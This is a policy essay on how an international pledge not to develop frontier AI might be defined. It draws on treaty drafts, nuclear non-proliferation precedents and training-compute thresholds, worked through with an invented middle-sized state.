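# Defining what a state gives up when it pledges not to develop frontier AI

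## What the pledge is and what its definition has to do

A non-development pledge is a state's binding promise not to develop frontier AI, made in order to join an international regime. Frontier AI means general-purpose models at or near the highest capability that exists at the time, such as those that run the leading chatbots and coding agents. The regime might be a treaty organisation with its own inspectors, or a looser coalition around the countries that build such models. In return, the state gets a seat in the regime and usually something more tangible, such as access to models or chips, or a promise of protection.

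### The bargain

The countries that lead in AI have a reason to want this pledge from countries that do not. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) estimates that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If the United States and China both paused, the next developer in line would probably catch up in a couple of years without enforcement elsewhere. The paper comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a US organisation that wants AI development halted worldwide before it reaches superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. The estimates are rough and date from late 2025. The same reasoning applies to milder aims, because any restraint the leaders accept delays development only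 until the followers catch up.

A state that signs the pledge seems at first to give up little. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, expected that by 2030 a frontier training run could need tens of millions of top-end chips and the electricity of a city of a million people, after cumulative investments of hundreds of billions of dollars. Most states were never going to do that. But they can adapt, copy or imitate a model that somebody else paid for, so the hard part of the definition is how to treat those activities.

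Proposals differ on what the state gets back. Scher and colleagues mention security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses, with possible sanctions against states that stay out. Belfield suggests a "Secure Chips Agreement", under which only countries that comply with an international agency's safeguards may import the most advanced chips. These chips go out of date within years or even months, so a state cannot stockpile them and then leave the agreement. But under Belfield's agreement, countries accept only oversight in exchange for chips and could still train a frontier model, which a non-development pledge would forbid. Finished models are also worth trading. *US control of frontier AI looms over NATO summit* (Stanciuc, 2026) described how Washington decides which allies may use the models most capable in cyber operations.

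Suppliers can also cut off what they have promised. Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, wrote that two of the most capable American models were unavailable worldwide for 18 days in June 2026 because of the US government. A state that had given up building its own models would have had to rely on those it already held. A sensible negotiator would ask for a guarantee of supply and closely examine any clause that forbids holding models at home.

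A regime of this sort also raises an objection of fairness. Belfield concedes that it invites the complaint critics have long made about the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), that it divides states into those that may have a dangerous capability and those that may not. At a UN summit on AI safety in Barbados in November 2026, the host, Prime Minister Mia Mottley, said that every country should have the chance to build, test and use AI on its own terms, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). The more building a pledge forbids, the more it conflicts with Mottley's position.

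### Pledges and drafts so far

As of early December 2026, no state is known to have made a non-development pledge, and the regime that a pledging state would join does not exist either. At the close of the Barbados summit, UN Secretary-General António Guterres urged member states to develop a multilateral framework within a year. allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026) makes clear that this was a call to begin discussions.

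Governments have signed statements that are weaker than a pledge not to develop frontier AI or that concern something else. Leaders from 20 countries and the president of the European Commission signed *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), which the President of the Republic of Finland published on 21 September. They ask UN members to explore an institution that could set standards and enable verification, but they do not renounce anything themselves. In November ten states, including the United States, India, the United Arab Emirates and Britain, signed the San Francisco Declaration. *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology* (Combs, 2026) describes it as an effort against the unauthorised transfer and misuse of technology, which is closer to a promise to prevent AI from leaking than to a promise not to build it.

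Other recent pledges come from companies. In the Paris Call of November 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral promised shutdown mechanisms. The French group CeSIA complained that the text lacks teeth (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*). In the newest pledge, the Dumfries House Principles, several leading developers agreed to ten principles for responsible development (LaCasse, 4 December, *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*).

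Some legislators want their own countries to go further. More than 70 British MPs and peers asked their government to back a ban on superintelligence, but the government said this was not the right approach (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). In the United States, a bill from Sanders and Casar, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, would ban superintelligence nationally, pause advanced AI until a new regulator has rules in place, and make it US policy to seek international agreements to the same end.

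So the wording of a pledge would have to come from drafts by researchers and campaigners. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, reviewed most of those that existed by early 2025. The candidates are:

- The MIRI draft by Scher and colleagues. Its first article, according to MIRI's *Summary*, forbids signatories to develop or deploy superintelligence or to let anyone in their jurisdiction work towards it, and later articles add limits on training, chips and research.
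- Miotti and Wasil's Treaty on the Prohibition of Dangerous Artificial Intelligence, which caps the computation that anyone may use to train a model and has the parties review the cap at least once a year in Geneva.
- Bilge's Treaty on Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cooperation, which reserves large training runs for a joint international laboratory and forbids the very largest outright.
- The Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC), a plan under which a single international body would develop all models above a certain size.
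- The proposal of the campaign group PauseAI, which draws its line by computation, by the size of the model and by whether developers expect it to outperform GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023.
- The framework convention of Cass-Beggs and colleagues, which forbids development that carries an "unacceptable risk" until adequate means of control exist.
- The conditional treaty that Scholefield and colleagues themselves recommend, in which a network of national AI safety institutes audits large projects and may pause them.

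None of these drafts fits the pledge as it stands. Most bind all parties alike, whereas a pledging state accepts a limit that the leading countries may not. Several also target superintelligence, which nobody has built yet, so a state could train a model equal to the best in the world today and argue that it had not breached the ban. The drafts' operational limits are more useful than their headline prohibitions, and judging those limits requires knowing how developers make a model.

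### How a frontier model comes about

Developers train large models on thousands of specialised chips wired together in a data centre. Computing capacity is usually measured in "H100-equivalents". One H100-equivalent is the capacity of a single Nvidia H100 chip, whatever the actual hardware. MIRI estimates that a cluster of 16 costs roughly $500,000 in 2025 prices, about what a well-funded university laboratory has.

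The first stage of training, usually the largest, is pre-training. The model starts as an enormous set of random numbers. A program gives it some text, has it predict what comes next, measures the error, and shifts every number slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. After trillions of words, the model has learned grammar, facts, programming and a good deal of reasoning. This process consists of arithmetic on decimal numbers, and each addition or multiplication is one floating-point operation, or FLOP. The size of a training run is the total number of these operations. (The same letters often stand for operations per second, which measures the speed of a chip rather than the size of a run.) By Belfield's figures, OpenAI's 2019 model GPT-2 took about 2 × 10²¹ FLOP and GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵, ten thousand times as much.

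Developers then train the model further, a stage some legal texts call post-training. They may fine-tune the model by training it on a smaller set of chosen examples, such as good answers to medical questions. Or they may use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, a person or a program scores the attempts, and training makes the successful behaviour more likely. Anyone who has the model can train it further, including people who had no part in pre-training. Scholefield and colleagues record a disagreement over whether a computation limit should count only pre-training or also the computation developers use afterwards, a choice that changes what a given limit permits.

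Training a frontier model produces a file containing the final values of its weights, which are hundreds of billions or trillions of numbers. A trillion weights at one byte each take up a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive, so copying the file costs almost nothing even though making it costs a fortune. Some developers keep their weights secret and sell access to the model over the internet. Others publish the weights, and anyone can then download and alter these "open-weight" models.

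Inference is running a finished model to get answers or work out of it. It also needs chips, often the same ones used for training, so inspectors under the MIRI draft would first have to establish whether a data centre is using existing models or training new ones.

Distillation is a shortcut through this sequence. A developer puts many questions to a strong model, the teacher, and trains a different model, the student, to reproduce its outputs. The student can acquire much of the teacher's skill for a fraction of the original cost. The developer doesn't need the teacher's weights, and an ordinary customer account may be enough.

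The word "frontier" needs care because what counts as frontier changes over time. Belfield defines frontier models as the largest yet by training computation that may also threaten national security, so a model stops qualifying once larger ones are trained. Meanwhile, it takes less and less computation to reach a given level of ability. Scher and colleagues list DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese open-weight model, among the near-frontier models of 2025, at about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. That is a fifth of what GPT-4 had taken two years earlier.

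A promise "not to develop frontier AI" can mean two different things. If the frontier is the level of the best models at any given time, a state that signs in 2026 may build in 2029 what it had promised not to build, as long as others have built better models by then. If the frontier is fixed at the level on the day of signature, the state stays bound even as that level becomes cheap and common, and after some years the promise may cover software that students run at home. The drafters have to choose one of these meanings or name somebody to adjust the threshold over time.

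### An invented pledging state

Definitions are easier to compare when each is applied to the same country. Suppose the pledging state is middle-sized and fairly prosperous and does not make its own chips. It has 5,000 H100-equivalents, which would have cost a little over $150 million at MIRI's price. Its national laboratory has engineers who know how to train models. Its servers hold several open-weight models, and its ministries and companies pay for access to foreign models over the internet.

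These resources are modest but not trivial. An H100 performs around 10¹⁵ operations a second at the precision common in training, and real runs achieve perhaps 40% of that, so the whole stock would deliver about 1.7 × 10²³ FLOP a day. The laboratory could match the computation behind DeepSeek-R1 in a little over three weeks and that behind GPT-4 in about four months, if it had the data and the skill and used the chips for nothing else. It could not come near the scale of the runs that Belfield foresaw for 2030, but it could do a great deal with the open-weight models it already has and the answers it buys from abroad.

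### Five tests for a definition

A definition that both this state and its partners could live with has to do well on five questions.

- Can the state know beforehand whether an act is forbidden? The director of the national laboratory needs an answer before the run starts. Belfield points out that developers often learn what a model can do only after training it, or even after releasing it. The bill by Sanders and Casar adds a further uncertainty, since it covers systems that someone could "easily" modify to reach human-level abilities, and so the status of a model may turn on what others later do to it.
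- Does the rule track danger? Most rules forbid a stand-in for the thing people fear. Scholefield and colleagues describe training computation as an initial filter, because it tends to rise together with capability. Scher and colleagues warn that the link drifts: at the same computation, later models are more capable, because algorithms and data improve.
- Can others detect a breach? Chips are expensive and specialised, and a frontier run takes thousands of them, which is the reason Scher and colleagues give for thinking that verification is practical. A copied file gives outsiders far less to look for.
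- Can the state reach the same result by permitted means? If so, the definition has a loophole: an act that it permits although the act produces what the pledge was meant to prevent. For the invented state the obvious places to look are the open-weight models and the paid accounts, since both let it start from abilities that others have already trained.
- Does ordinary use of AI stay lawful? The MIRI draft expressly leaves room for uses such as medical diagnosis and industrial automation, and sets its limits so as to exclude most household and personal computing. A state that had to switch off its hospitals' software would probably not sign, and if it did sign it would have a strong motive to cheat.

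The two sides will weigh these questions differently. The pledging state cares most about knowing what the pledge allows and about keeping the AI it already uses. Its partners care more about danger, detection and loopholes. Improving a definition on one test often weakens it on another. For instance, if the drafters close a loophole by forbidding all further training, they also stop the laboratory from adapting an open-weight model to the national language, a project that poses very little danger.

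## Which acts are covered: developing, assisting, acquiring and possessing

Drafters of a pledge must define a frontier model and also decide whether the state gives up researching, training, paying for, receiving or using one. Existing treaties differ a good deal in which acts they forbid. The Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons, one of the precedents that Scher and colleagues cite, bans using or transferring such lasers but not designing or testing them. The Treaty of Tlatelolco, which keeps nuclear weapons out of Latin America, bans their testing, use, manufacture, production, possession and control, and also forbids a state to encourage or take part in any of these acts.

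### How early the ban begins

The negotiators of the NPT argued about this in the 1960s. According to Shaker (2016), a negotiating history written in the late 1970s, Sweden's Alva Myrdal described manufacture as a long ladder with many rungs and asked at which rung the treaty should block the way. She thought that a ban on only the final act would come late, and that investigating scientists' laboratory research would be difficult and intrusive. She hoped the treaty could block manufacture somewhere in the middle.

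Engineers at the invented state's national laboratory try out ideas on small models, gather text in the national language, write software that spreads one training run over thousands of chips, reserve the chips, and start the run. If the pledge bans only "training", every step before the last is lawful. The laboratory could prepare everything and then finish a run the size of DeepSeek-R1's within weeks, leaving the state's partners little time to object. "Develop" would cover some of the earlier steps, but nobody can say exactly which, so the laboratory's director would not know whether gathering the text counts. "Research" would cover the small experiments too, but inspectors would then have to judge papers and notebooks. Some drafts restrict research alongside training despite that burden.

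The NPT forbids states without nuclear weapons to manufacture them, but it has no rule against preparing to do so or against helping with the preparations. A Soviet draft of 1965 would have banned the preparations, and an American draft would have banned outside help with them. Britain, Sweden and a few developing countries also argued against letting states without nuclear weapons make nuclear fuel. According to the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Actually, the NPT Doesn't Guarantee a Right to Make Nuclear Fuel*, other negotiators assured them that the matter would come up later, but it never did.

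For AI, a reasonable intermediate step would be committing chips to a particular large training run. This leaves a record and comes after the ordinary research that a pledging state will want to continue.

### Work done abroad or with others

A state that promises not to train frontier models "on its territory" could still let the laboratory train them abroad. If the laboratory rented 20,000 H100-equivalents from a foreign cloud company for three months, it would get about 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, three times what was used to train GPT-4. The state's own chips would need a year to do the same work.

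The Soviet draft of 1965 already covered manufacture at home or in another country, alone or with others. Shaker thinks the drafters had in mind West Germany, which had promised on joining NATO not to make atomic weapons in its own territory. The MIRI draft covers work abroad by having each party promise not to conduct training runs above the limit, without specifying where. Detecting runs abroad is harder because the cloud company holds the evidence. The country that hosts the company would have to make it report large customers. If that country is outside the regime, the partners would have to rely on intelligence work.

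A state could also contribute money instead of chips or engineers, for example by paying a tenth of the cost of a neighbour's training run in return for a copy of the finished weights. "Develop" probably does not cover a minority investor, so drafters who want to stop this need "finance" or "participate in". Taken literally, "finance" is far too broad. It would cover the ministries' subscriptions to foreign models, which help pay for the next ones, and shares in AI companies, which the public pension fund may well hold. A narrower rule would forbid paying towards a run in exchange for the weights or a say in how the developer builds the model, and would expressly allow buying services that any customer can buy.

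Suppose a dozen of the laboratory's engineers spend a year with a foreign developer. If the laboratory keeps paying their salaries, the state is taking part in the work. If they resign and emigrate, they are private individuals using a right to leave that human rights law protects, even though they may later come home with the knowledge. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, an earlier version of the MIRI draft published on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, treats funding, hosting, supervising, teaching and publishing as forbidden assistance to banned research. It also allows inspectors to monitor the jobs and whereabouts of people who used to work in restricted fields. Few democracies would accept that monitoring. A ban on paid secondments would be easier to accept and would still stop the state from organising the transfer itself.

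A ban on assistance can also cover giving it, receiving it, or both. Article II of the NPT bars states without nuclear weapons from seeking or receiving help in making them, but not from giving it. Shaker concludes that, on the literal wording, such a state may assist a nuclear power or even another non-nuclear state outside the treaty. In 1967 Egypt, then called the United Arab Republic, proposed an amendment to prohibit the second kind of help. The United States and the Soviet Union refused, replying that such help would count as a violation anyway because it would raise the presumption that the helper wanted the weapons for itself. Shaker considers these assurances valuable but no substitute for a precise prohibition.

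The superpowers' answer would be even weaker for AI, because the invented state could lease its chips to a developer in a country outside the regime just for the rent, without wanting to own the resulting model. So the pledge should forbid giving assistance as well as receiving it. It would need an exception for projects the regime approves, because the leading countries may want the state's engineers in a joint laboratory.

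### Receiving, holding and using a model

"Acquire" covers obtaining models that the state did not make, whether an ally hands over the weights or the state's intelligence service steals them. It does not cover weights the state already held when it signed. "Possess" would close that gap, but it could put the hypothetical state in breach on the first day because it already holds open-weight models. A pledge would normally not ban "use", because that would take away the access the state is joining the regime to secure.

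In an intermediate case, a foreign developer might install its model in the state's data centre in encrypted form and keep the key. Whether the state has then acquired the model depends on what counts as control. The same question arises under the NPT, which forbids states without nuclear weapons to receive either the weapons or control over them. Shaker adopts the legal scholar Eric Stein's view that a nuclear power must keep the final decision on firing and physical custody secure enough that nobody else could take the weapons away. By analogy, the state has not acquired the model as long as only the developer can unlock the file and the developer can also switch the model off.

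The nuclear case shows where such an arrangement can go wrong. The United States keeps nuclear bombs in several allied countries whose own aircraft might deliver them in a war, and Hood, in *The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty's Gordian Knot* (2026), calls the legality of this nuclear sharing an intractable problem. A contract that gave the state the key in an emergency would raise the same legal dispute. The arrangement would also be harder to undo than nuclear sharing, because the state could keep a copy of the file after returning it, which an ally can't do with a bomb.

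### The state's own conduct and everyone else's

Now suppose that a privately funded start-up in the capital, rather than the state or its laboratory, rents the same foreign cloud and trains the same model. A promise that "the state shall not develop frontier AI" would not clearly cover this. Under general international law, a state is responsible for its own organs and for people it directs. It is responsible for other private actors only if it had a duty to stop them and failed to do what it reasonably could.

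Egypt raised this gap too in the NPT talks. It wanted each nuclear power to ensure that no person or company under its jurisdiction took part in a forbidden act, and Nigeria proposed a similar duty for every party. The superpowers again refused. According to Shaker, the United States argued that its law already kept nuclear weapons work under government control, so the undertakings of governments were the ones that mattered. That 1967 argument does not carry over to AI, because private companies build most of the leading models.

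Later treaties are more explicit. The Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty obliges each party to prohibit and prevent nuclear explosions anywhere under its jurisdiction or control. The Chemical Weapons Convention requires parties to pass criminal laws that also cover their nationals abroad, and the United States did so in 1998. American diplomats have since read a similar duty into the NPT itself. The New Paradigms Forum's *NPT Article IV* sets out their position that states without nuclear weapons should have the laws needed to enforce Article II. Under the MIRI draft, each party agrees both not to conduct training runs above the limits and not to permit any entity within its jurisdiction to do so.

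The two promises need different standards. A state can guarantee what its own laboratory does, but not that every company will obey the law. If every private offence counted as a breach by the state, officials would have a reason to hide what they find. The second promise should instead require the government to make the act a crime at home and for its nationals abroad, make companies report large training runs, and stop and disclose any violation it discovers. The partners can check most of these duties from public records, although they would still need evidence that the government applies its laws.

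### Defining the forbidden thing by purpose

Article II of the NPT forbids states without nuclear weapons to "manufacture" them, but the treaty doesn't define the word. The best-known interpretation is in a written statement that William Foster, director of the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, gave the Senate in July 1968. *Iran's Nuclear Program* (Kerr 2009) reprints the statement. The United States thought a comprehensive definition impossible, so Foster offered what arms controllers now call the Foster criteria. Facts showing that the purpose of an activity was to acquire a nuclear explosive would tend to show a breach. Building a prototype would count as manufacture, and so would making components that can only be used in a nuclear explosive. Enriching uranium for a peaceful programme would not in itself be a breach if it was under international safeguards.

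This reading kept civil nuclear power lawful and let inspectors check for violations by counting uranium and plutonium. Weapons work without nuclear material is much harder to check. Mohamed ElBaradei, then head of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), said in 2005 that the agency had no all-encompassing mandate to look for every computer study on weaponisation. James Acton, a physicist who studies arms control, argued in Arms Control Wonk's *What Does Article IV Mean?* (2008) that peaceful intent is impossible to determine in practice.

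In 2005 the US State Department concluded that Iran had violated Article II of the NPT. It inferred the purpose of Iran's nuclear program from a pattern that included years of secrecy, covert procurement, failures to report to inspectors and no reasonable economic justification. The Congressional Research Service's *Iran's Nuclear Program*, a later edition of Kerr's report, notes that not all experts accept that a state's apparent intentions can establish a violation. The treaty has no procedure for settling the question, and the Security Council never declared Iran in violation of the NPT. The Council acted instead on the IAEA's finding that Iran had broken its safeguards agreement. Inspectors could check compliance with that agreement, and the breaches largely involved undeclared material and facilities.

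A purpose test would work less well for AI. Foster could point to components used only in bombs, but the chips, text and software for a frontier training run also serve smaller, permitted runs. Nor would it help to separate civil from military purposes. That line is blurred even in the NPT, which never defines "peaceful purpose"; Jonas and Braunstein (2018) argue in *What's Intent Got to Do with It?* that the term excludes fuel for naval reactors. A pledge not to develop frontier AI would also cover a frontier model that the state trains for its hospitals, so the forbidden purpose would have to be reaching the frontier. A laboratory that wants its model to be as good as possible could hardly prove that it had a lower aim.

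The Chemical Weapons Convention combines a purpose test with lists of chemicals. It treats toxic chemicals as weapons unless the holder intends them for a permitted purpose, such as medicine or industry, and their types and quantities are consistent with that purpose. Separate schedules name the chemicals that states must declare and inspectors may check. Inspectors can take a sample, identify a listed substance and compare the amount with the plant's records. The purpose test also covers unlisted chemicals, so the Novichok nerve agents were already chemical weapons before member states added them to the schedules. But unlisted chemicals in ordinary factories get far less scrutiny, and whether they count as weapons still depends on their purpose.

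A list for AI might name models or training methods. Molecules don't change, but a list of frontier models would be out of date within months. The MIRI draft instead lists approved techniques for its larger permitted runs, so a new method is forbidden until an international official approves it. The ban therefore covers new methods automatically, but every improvement has to wait for approval.

### Defining it by number, or not at all

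The Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty, which has not entered into force, would ban all nuclear explosions, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty*. The treaty does not define "explosion", which spared the negotiators an argument over which tiny laboratory experiments to allow. Seismometers can detect large tests from other continents, but the smallest tests may leave no signal that outsiders can read. The United States interprets the ban as allowing no nuclear yield and has accused Russia of experiments that produced some, which Russia denies. "Frontier AI" would be a worse term to leave undefined, because everyone agrees that a ten-kiloton blast is an explosion, but two honest governments could disagree about most of the models that the invented state might train.

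A numerical cap can still lead to disputes over measurement. Scher and colleagues argue that such caps pre-empt disputes over qualitative language, and one of their examples is the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974, in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons. But the two countries spent years disputing how to measure the yield. Seismologists estimate it from the strength of the waves that a test sends through the ground, which also depends on the rock. The rock under the main Soviet site in Kazakhstan carried the waves better than the rock in Nevada, so a formula based on Nevada tests overstated Soviet yields. In the 1980s the United States accused the Soviet Union of likely violations, and many seismologists disagreed. The two governments finally measured explosions at each other's sites in 1988 and agreed on new verification rules in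 1990, the year the United States ratified the treaty.

Still, the number helped because both sides knew what they disagreed about, and a joint experiment could narrow the disagreement. No experiment could have narrowed the disagreement over Iran's intentions.

A cap on training computation would be easier to obey than a cap on explosive yield, because a laboratory can calculate a run's FLOP beforehand and stop at the limit, while a bomb can turn out stronger than its designers expected. Compliance would be harder for outsiders to check. An underground test shakes the ground in other countries, but a training run sends out no comparable signal, so verification depends on access to chips and records. The cap should also specify how to count operations, since chips can do arithmetic at different levels of precision. The MIRI draft counts either the total operations or their equivalent in a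 standard 16-bit format, whichever is higher. FLOP is also only a proxy for what a model can do, whereas kilotons measured the force of the weapon itself.

The MIRI draft also assumes that any unauthorised AI development that breaks its training limits is aimed at creating superintelligence, so inspectors need to prove only the breach. A non-development pledge could do the same. The director of the hypothetical laboratory could then check a planned run against a numerical limit before starting it, and nobody would have to guess the laboratory's motives.

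With only a numerical limit, the laboratory could still split one project into several runs, each just below the limit. A purpose clause could cover this if it relied on observable evidence, such as undeclared data centres or chip purchases through front companies. The pledge would also have to name the body that assesses this evidence, which the NPT failed to do.

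## A limit on the computation used in training

Most drafts that put a number on "frontier AI" cap the floating-point operations (FLOP) that a developer may use to train one model. Miotti (2023), in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, made such a cap the main provision of a treaty. Many drafters would rather limit what a model can do. But a developer knows the FLOP of a run in advance and learns what the model can do only after training, when, according to MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement*, it may be too late to contain the model.

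Training computation can stand in for a model's capability because of scaling laws. When developers use more computation, and divide it sensibly between a larger model and more text, the model's errors in predicting text shrink along a smooth curve. Companies use the curve to forecast the results of a large run from a few small ones. But training computation is only a loose guide to danger, because the curve forecasts prediction error, and nobody has a reliable way to convert that into a measure of dangerous skills, such as finding security holes. The curve also holds only while algorithms and data stay the same.

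In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) considered other measures, such as how fast chips move data in and out of memory and how fast they exchange it with each other. Both speeds affect what a cluster can train, but the researchers judged them too complicated and variable to use as a trigger. They also argued against making tests for dangerous abilities the main trigger, since they can miss dangers nobody thought to test for.

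### Estimating the size of a run

One way to estimate a run starts from the model:

training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are roughly the model's weights, and a token is a piece of text, on average a bit shorter than an English word. Predicting each token takes about one multiplication and one addition per parameter, and working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about four more operations. DeepSeek-V3, the Chinese open-weight model from which DeepSeek made R1, uses 37 billion of its parameters for each token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. At six operations per parameter per token, that comes to about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, close to the 3 × 10²⁴ that Scher and colleagues report.

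The other way starts from the hardware:

training FLOP ≈ chips × speed of each chip × utilisation × time

Utilisation is the share of the chips' top speed that a run achieves in practice. An H100 can do about 2 × 10¹⁵ operations a second on 8-bit numbers, twice its speed on 16-bit ones. With 8-bit numbers and 50% utilisation, the invented state's 5,000 H100-equivalents would do about 5 × 10¹⁸ operations a second, or 4.3 × 10²³ a day. They would reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about 2.3 days and 10²⁶ FLOP in about 234 days. With 16-bit numbers and 40% utilisation, each run would take two and a half times as long.

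The laboratory's director can use the first formula to plan a run, and inspectors can use the second afterwards if they have the chip records. Number format matters to both. If the pledge counted an 8-bit operation as half a 16-bit one, the laboratory could double its permitted run by switching from 16-bit to 8-bit. The MIRI draft prevents this by using whichever count is higher.

### Where the drafts put the limit

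In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) compared eight proposals for international agreements and found four that give a numerical limit on training computation. One is Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* (2023), an essay revised in 2025 that argues against building human-level AI. Another is *A Narrow Path*, a later plan by Miotti and colleagues that would channel all frontier development through one international body. The table also shows how long the invented state's own chips would take to reach each banned level of computation.

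| Proposal | Training banned above | Lower line | Time for 5,000 H100s to reach the ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10²⁴ FLOP | 10²² FLOP (approval and monitoring) | 2.3 days |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10²⁵ FLOP | none given | 23 days |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10²⁷ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP (licence) | 6.4 years |
| *Keep the Future Human* | 10²⁷ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP (reporting) | 6.4 years |

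Koopmanschap and Barten describe two of the entries differently from the original works. They list 10²⁵ as the ban in Al Ramiah and colleagues' paper, which Koopmanschap co-wrote, but the body of that paper mentions it as a figure that regulatory proposals often cite. They also class Aguirre's lower threshold as licensing, but Aguirre's essay requires only reporting at that level.

The two highest bans would make a poor non-development pledge because both plans are meant to stop superintelligence everywhere, so they can allow training at the existing frontier. Aguirre notes that 10²⁷ FLOP was more than anyone had yet used to train a model. Under that limit, a pledging state could still rent enough foreign chips to match the largest run of early 2025. A ban at 10²⁵ would stop the state from repeating GPT-4's training from scratch, which took 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, but not DeepSeek-R1's, which took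 4 × 10²⁴. Only the 10²⁴ limit would rule out both.

The lower threshold, 10²² FLOP, matters more to the laboratory's daily work. The laboratory's chips would reach it in 34 minutes. Training a model in the national language with 10 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens would take 6 × 10²³ FLOP, or about a day and a half on all the chips. That is far above the lower threshold but below the ban in the MIRI draft. The state would therefore have to submit all its training code and an estimate of the FLOP, and give the regime's staff supervised access to all its training data. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve the run in writing, and the regime could pause it later if the model looked worrying. Scher and colleagues allow exemptions for uses such as medical technology and self-driving vehicles, but a general language model would probably not get one.

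### The case for 10²⁴

Nobody knows how much computation it would take to train a superintelligence, or an AI that could do AI research by itself, and MIRI would rather stop too early than too late. In 2025 it also thought existing models might be close to some dangerous abilities. AI companies had begun to say they could not rule out that their models would give novices substantial help with biological or chemical weapons. MIRI also expected that an agreement would take one or two years to enter into force and that methods would improve in that time, so the limit needed a margin.

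The limit is slightly below the computation used to train the near-frontier open-weight models of 2025, DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B. A training run of that size would cost around a million dollars. Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models that already exceeded the limit in mid-2025. They point out that arms treaties have set limits below existing levels before. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, for example, required the United States and other naval powers to scrap dozens of warships. The invented state has never trained a model above the limit, so it would not have to scrap any.

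MIRI concedes that a higher limit would be easier to monitor, because other countries are much more likely to notice 100,000 chips working on a 10²⁶ FLOP training run than 1,000 chips working on a 10²⁴ FLOP one. It gave this advantage little weight. MIRI also calls its choice of limit a gamble that 10²⁴ FLOP, with the algorithms and data available before the agreement, is not enough to train a superintelligence.

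That gamble matters less for a non-development pledge, which is meant to keep a state away from the frontier. The pledge needs a limit below the computation required to train a near-frontier model, and drafters can estimate that amount from existing models. I think this is the best argument for a limit of 10²⁴ operations in a pledge signed in 2025, and it is also a reason to recalculate the limit for any later date.

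When MIRI posted its reasoning on the forum LessWrong, a reader objected that the limit was far below the thresholds in existing laws. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if it was trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. California's SB 53, a transparency law passed in 2025, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶. The reader expected politicians to reply that regulators do not consider a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP to be frontier. The reader also thought legislators had chosen their thresholds for political feasibility rather than safety, and one of MIRI's authors agreed.

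The legal thresholds serve a different purpose from the pledge's limit. They determine which developers have to test, report and take precautions, and crossing them is lawful. Legislators have a reason to keep these duties to a few large companies. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) counted about 20 models that appeared to exceed the EU's threshold at the end of 2024. Still, the reader was right about the politics. If the invented state belonged to the EU, its government would have to defend at home why a company's training run of 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP would break the pledge without triggering the EU's presumption of systemic risk.

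Another reader of the post asked what limit anyone could enforce. If a superintelligence needed only 10²⁰ FLOP, which is about 27 hours on one H100, no government could stop people from training one, so a plan should not depend on stopping them. This means drafters cannot lower a limit indefinitely, but it is not an argument against a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in particular.

### What counts as one run

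The MIRI draft defines a training run broadly, as any process that adjusts a model's parameters by learning, from pre-training to reinforcement learning, and includes large searches for good training settings. But the draft has no rule for adding runs together. The laboratory could pre-train a model to 9 × 10²³ FLOP, save the weights, and resume a week later. The second run would count as further training, for which the limit is lower, at 10²³ FLOP. Twenty such runs of 9 × 10²² FLOP each would bring the total to 2.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Inspectors would have to approve each run and could refuse, but none of the runs would breach the numerical limits.

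The EU's rule applies its threshold to the "cumulative" computation used for training. Recital 111, part of the AI Act's explanatory preamble, counts the computation used in everything developers do to enhance a model before deployment, including pre-training, generating synthetic data and fine-tuning. SB 53's threshold of 10²⁶ operations similarly covers the original run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. Pistillo and Villalobos read SB 1047, an earlier Californian bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, as counting fine-tuning only if the starting model was already above 10²⁶. On that reading, a developer could have stopped just short of the threshold and called the rest of the training fine-tuning.

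A cumulative rule must specify whose computation counts toward the total. The invented state already holds open-weight models that took more than 10²⁴ FLOP to train. If the total includes the original developer's computation, the laboratory breaches the pledge with the first step of fine-tuning, even if it only wants to teach a model the national language. If the total includes only the state's own computation, the laboratory can start from a model that another developer trained with 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP and add almost 10²⁴ more. Neither result is acceptable, so the MIRI draft sets a separate cap on further training.

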